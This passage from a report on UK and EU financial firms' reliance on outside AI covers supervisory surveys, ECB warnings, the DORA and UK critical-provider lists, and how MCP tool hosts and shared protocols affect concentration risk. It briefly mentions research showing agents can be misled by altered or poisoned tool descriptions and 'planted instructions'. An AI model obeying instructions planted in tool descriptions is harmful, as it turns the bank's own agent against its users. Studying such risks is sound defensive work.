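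Requiring a login at each server would not have helped, because the exposed credential belonged to the host and gave control of the servers without a login. Checking a tool's author would not have revealed the problem either. But one repair protected all the customers. If 3,000 developers had each run their own server with a similar fault, many would probably still have it.

For most small tools, a competent host is probably safer than the developer's own machine. The bank should worry more about what the host can access than about the host's size, as the Drift thefts showed. The bank can use a large host for public registry lookups at little risk, but refuse to give that host a token for the accounts mailbox.

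### Outside AI in British and euro area finance

Financial authorities have started to measure how much firms rely on outside AI. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the Bank of England's fourth survey with the FCA. Wraight (2026) reports the main results in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, where "high-materiality" systems are the ones firms consider most important.

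| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party share of all AI systems | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| Third-party share of high-materiality systems | Not given | 35% | 53% |
| High-materiality share of all AI systems | Not given | 16% | 7% |

Firms reported more high-materiality systems in 2026 than in 2024, but they also have many more minor ones, so the last row does not mean that the problem is shrinking. The third-party share of high-materiality systems also rose from 35% to 53%, so the number of these systems from outside suppliers must have grown by more than half.

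These percentages measure how much firms rely on outside suppliers, not whether they rely on the same ones. If the 53% came from a hundred suppliers, the failure of one would do limited harm. The 2024 figures on the three largest providers are a better measure of shared dependence. The 2026 percentages are also weighted towards a few big users, because ten firms reported 43% of all the systems.

Firms know much less about the AI they buy than about their own. About 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of third-party systems, compared with 77% for their own systems, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. Wraight reports that 40% now rate dependence on critical third parties as a high or severe concern, and 63% expect to within one to three years.

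In November 2026, the ECB similarly warned of "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" in the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), a paper in the same review argues that banks and asset managers could face shared risks even if they use AI for different tasks. For example, if a bank scores loans and a fund manages shares with the same model, an outage would stop both activities.

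Trouble can also spread without an outage. Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l'IA* reports that the ECB also described how similar investment decisions could spread through the system. Agents with outside tools face an equivalent risk when many of them accept the same false answer at once. If a lookup service wrongly listed a large company as dissolved, a thousand invoice agents could all hold its payments on the same day, even though every system appeared to be working.

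The ECB advises firms to map their AI and cloud dependencies and to plan fallbacks across several providers and regions. Its paper also calls for better data on AI use and stronger oversight of critical providers. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) likewise concludes that advances in AI are tying financial firms more closely together through shared technologies and providers.

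### The EU and UK lists of critical providers

An individual bank can do little about the whole system's dependence, so the EU and the UK have given financial authorities direct oversight of some suppliers. The two regimes differ in several ways:

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the providers | The three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) | The Treasury |
| Providers so far | 19, in November 2025 | Nine: four in July 2026 and five that November |
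| Main test | Systemic importance, support for critical or important functions, and how easily firms could replace the provider | Whether the provider's failure could disrupt many financial firms at once |
| Powers | Request information, investigate, inspect and make recommendations, with financial penalties in some circumstances | Apply resilience rules to the provider and oversee its critical services |
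| Who oversees them | A lead overseer from among the ESAs | The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA jointly |

The ESAs began with the registers of technology contracts that DORA requires firms to keep. They then worked with national supervisors to assess each provider, and gave those they judged critical a chance to object before the final decision, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They aim to check that the designated providers manage their own technology risks properly. The 19 include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

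The first four providers the UK named "critical" were subsidiaries of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. The Treasury had found that more than 65% of UK organisations rely on these four for their infrastructure, according to Stanciuc (2026), *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*. That figure covers organisations in general, not only financial firms. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, which supply services such as investment software, market data and payments technology.

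Both regimes are narrow in scope. Wraight (2026) explains in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that UK oversight covers only specific services that matter to the whole financial system, not the rest of the company. The government expects the list of designated companies to stay short, though the law sets no maximum. Designation is not a licence or a seal of approval, and it could mislead a bank that read it as one.

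In the EU, the overseer relies mainly on recommendations. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report that authorities may have limited control over American cloud companies even though the list includes some of their EU subsidiaries. A company's US headquarters, rather than the subsidiary that answers to the overseer, may make the decisions that cause an outage.

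Many of the same providers serve both the EU and UK markets. In January 2026 the EU and UK authorities signed an agreement to cooperate on overseeing them, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). The agreement could spare providers some duplicate inspections and help each side learn of problems the other has found. Financial firms keep all their duties to manage suppliers under both regimes.

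### Whether AI developers will join the lists

Anthropic and OpenAI are on neither list. Google, which trains its own models, is on both through its cloud business, but that doesn't mean the authorities oversee those models. UK authorities would oversee them only if the Treasury's designation covered the service banks use to access them.

At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials said that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria for critical providers under DORA, the EU's digital resilience law for finance, in future. Marc Andries, who directs the ESAs' joint oversight under DORA, said that AI companies had shown interest in joining the regime. Business Quarter reports that the officials gave no timetable and announced no designation. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) reports only that DORA could "eventually" reach these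 companies.

The companies' interest is understandable. Oversight by one authority could reassure banks that now send each developer a long questionnaire, and a place on the list would confirm the developer's importance. But being listed would also bring inspections and possible penalties.

The ESAs plan to reassess which providers are critical using data from 2026, according to IBM's *One year into DORA application*. Those data may understate how much firms rely on AI developers. If a bank uses a model through a cloud company or another software supplier, its contract is with that supplier, so the developer appears in the register only if the bank also records it as a subcontractor. Unless the ESAs add up these indirect links, they will overestimate the cloud company's importance and underestimate the developer's.

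Until a developer joins the list, supervisors have to work through its customers. Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026) points out that the supervisors' 2026 statement on the technology risks of the most advanced AI models sets expectations for banks, insurers and other financial firms but puts no new legal duties on the developers. A bank can tell a developer what its supervisor expects, but it has to negotiate for the developer's cooperation.

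### Tool hosts and registries under the same criteria

A large tool host could in principle meet the EU's test if it were important across the financial system, supported critical or important functions, and were hard to replace. No published evidence suggests that Smithery or any similar host meets the test yet. Sohail's study shows that one host can carry many tools, but it does not cover whether any bank uses them for payments.

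The authorities might also miss a host that became critical. Their assessment starts from firms' registers, which can leave out free tools that come without a contract. The lookup firm would appear in a register if the bank had signed up for its service, but the host behind it might not, particularly if the bank considered the lookups minor. Many such omissions could hide the system-wide dependence that the regime is meant to find. Subcontracting is on the supervisors' agenda, according to Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), and it would be good to include hosts of agent tools.

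Network companies are stronger candidates than tool hosts, because banks' websites and many of their other suppliers may use the same networks as the agent tools. Cloudflare is not among the UK's nine. A regulator considering it would need to count all those uses together, and agent tools would probably be a small part of the total.

A registry is a poor fit for oversight by a financial regulator. If the official MCP registry went offline for a day, a bank's existing tools would keep working, and its developers could look in another catalogue. The greater danger is a false or hijacked entry that other catalogues copy. The registry's maintainers could reduce this risk by doing the checks they now leave to others, without a regulator requiring it.

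The protocol's software kits fit the regimes worst, even though nearly everyone uses them. Both regimes oversee companies that provide services, but the kits are free code that developers copy into their own products. If the bank's agent contained an unsafe default of the kind OX Security described, a supervisor could press the bank, or a listed cloud company that used the same code, to fix it, but would have no critical provider of the code itself to inspect.

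### Whether a common protocol makes suppliers easier to replace

One of the EU's criteria is how easily a bank could replace a supplier, and MCP makes replacement somewhat easier. A bank that changes its lookup service no longer has to write a new connection, because its agent can request a tool list from the new server in the same way as from the old one. The bank can also change the model and keep its tools, which gives it a little more bargaining power over the model provider.

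But while MCP standardises how messages travel, each author decides what their tools do. One lookup service may accept a company's name and return its full record, while another needs a registration number and returns only the company's status. The agent may therefore do worse with the new supplier's tools, as agents did with the altered tools in Liu and colleagues' tests. The bank would also have to check the new supplier, agree terms and issue new tokens, and MCP doesn't shorten that work.

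A new model needs even more testing. It may respond differently to the same tool descriptions, and Shaikh and Montaruli's results suggest it may be much easier to poison. A bank that switched models in a hurry during an outage could restore its service but lose much of its protection against planted instructions.

A shared protocol makes suppliers easier to replace, but it also moves some of the dependence to the protocol, because those suppliers all rely on the same standard and often the same software kits. This seems worthwhile on the whole. Unlike a hosted service, open code keeps working when its maintainer has an outage, and anyone can repair it. However, a serious flaw in a shared kit would affect both the old supplier and its replacement.

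Even a well-tested replacement may fail when many customers need it at once. The ECB's advice to plan fallbacks across providers works well if one bank loses its supplier. But if a major model provider went down, hundreds of banks and many other customers would turn to the remaining providers within the hour, and those providers might not have enough computing capacity for them all. A bank could pay to reserve capacity in advance. For its most urgent payments, it is safer to keep a procedure that clerks can carry out without any model.
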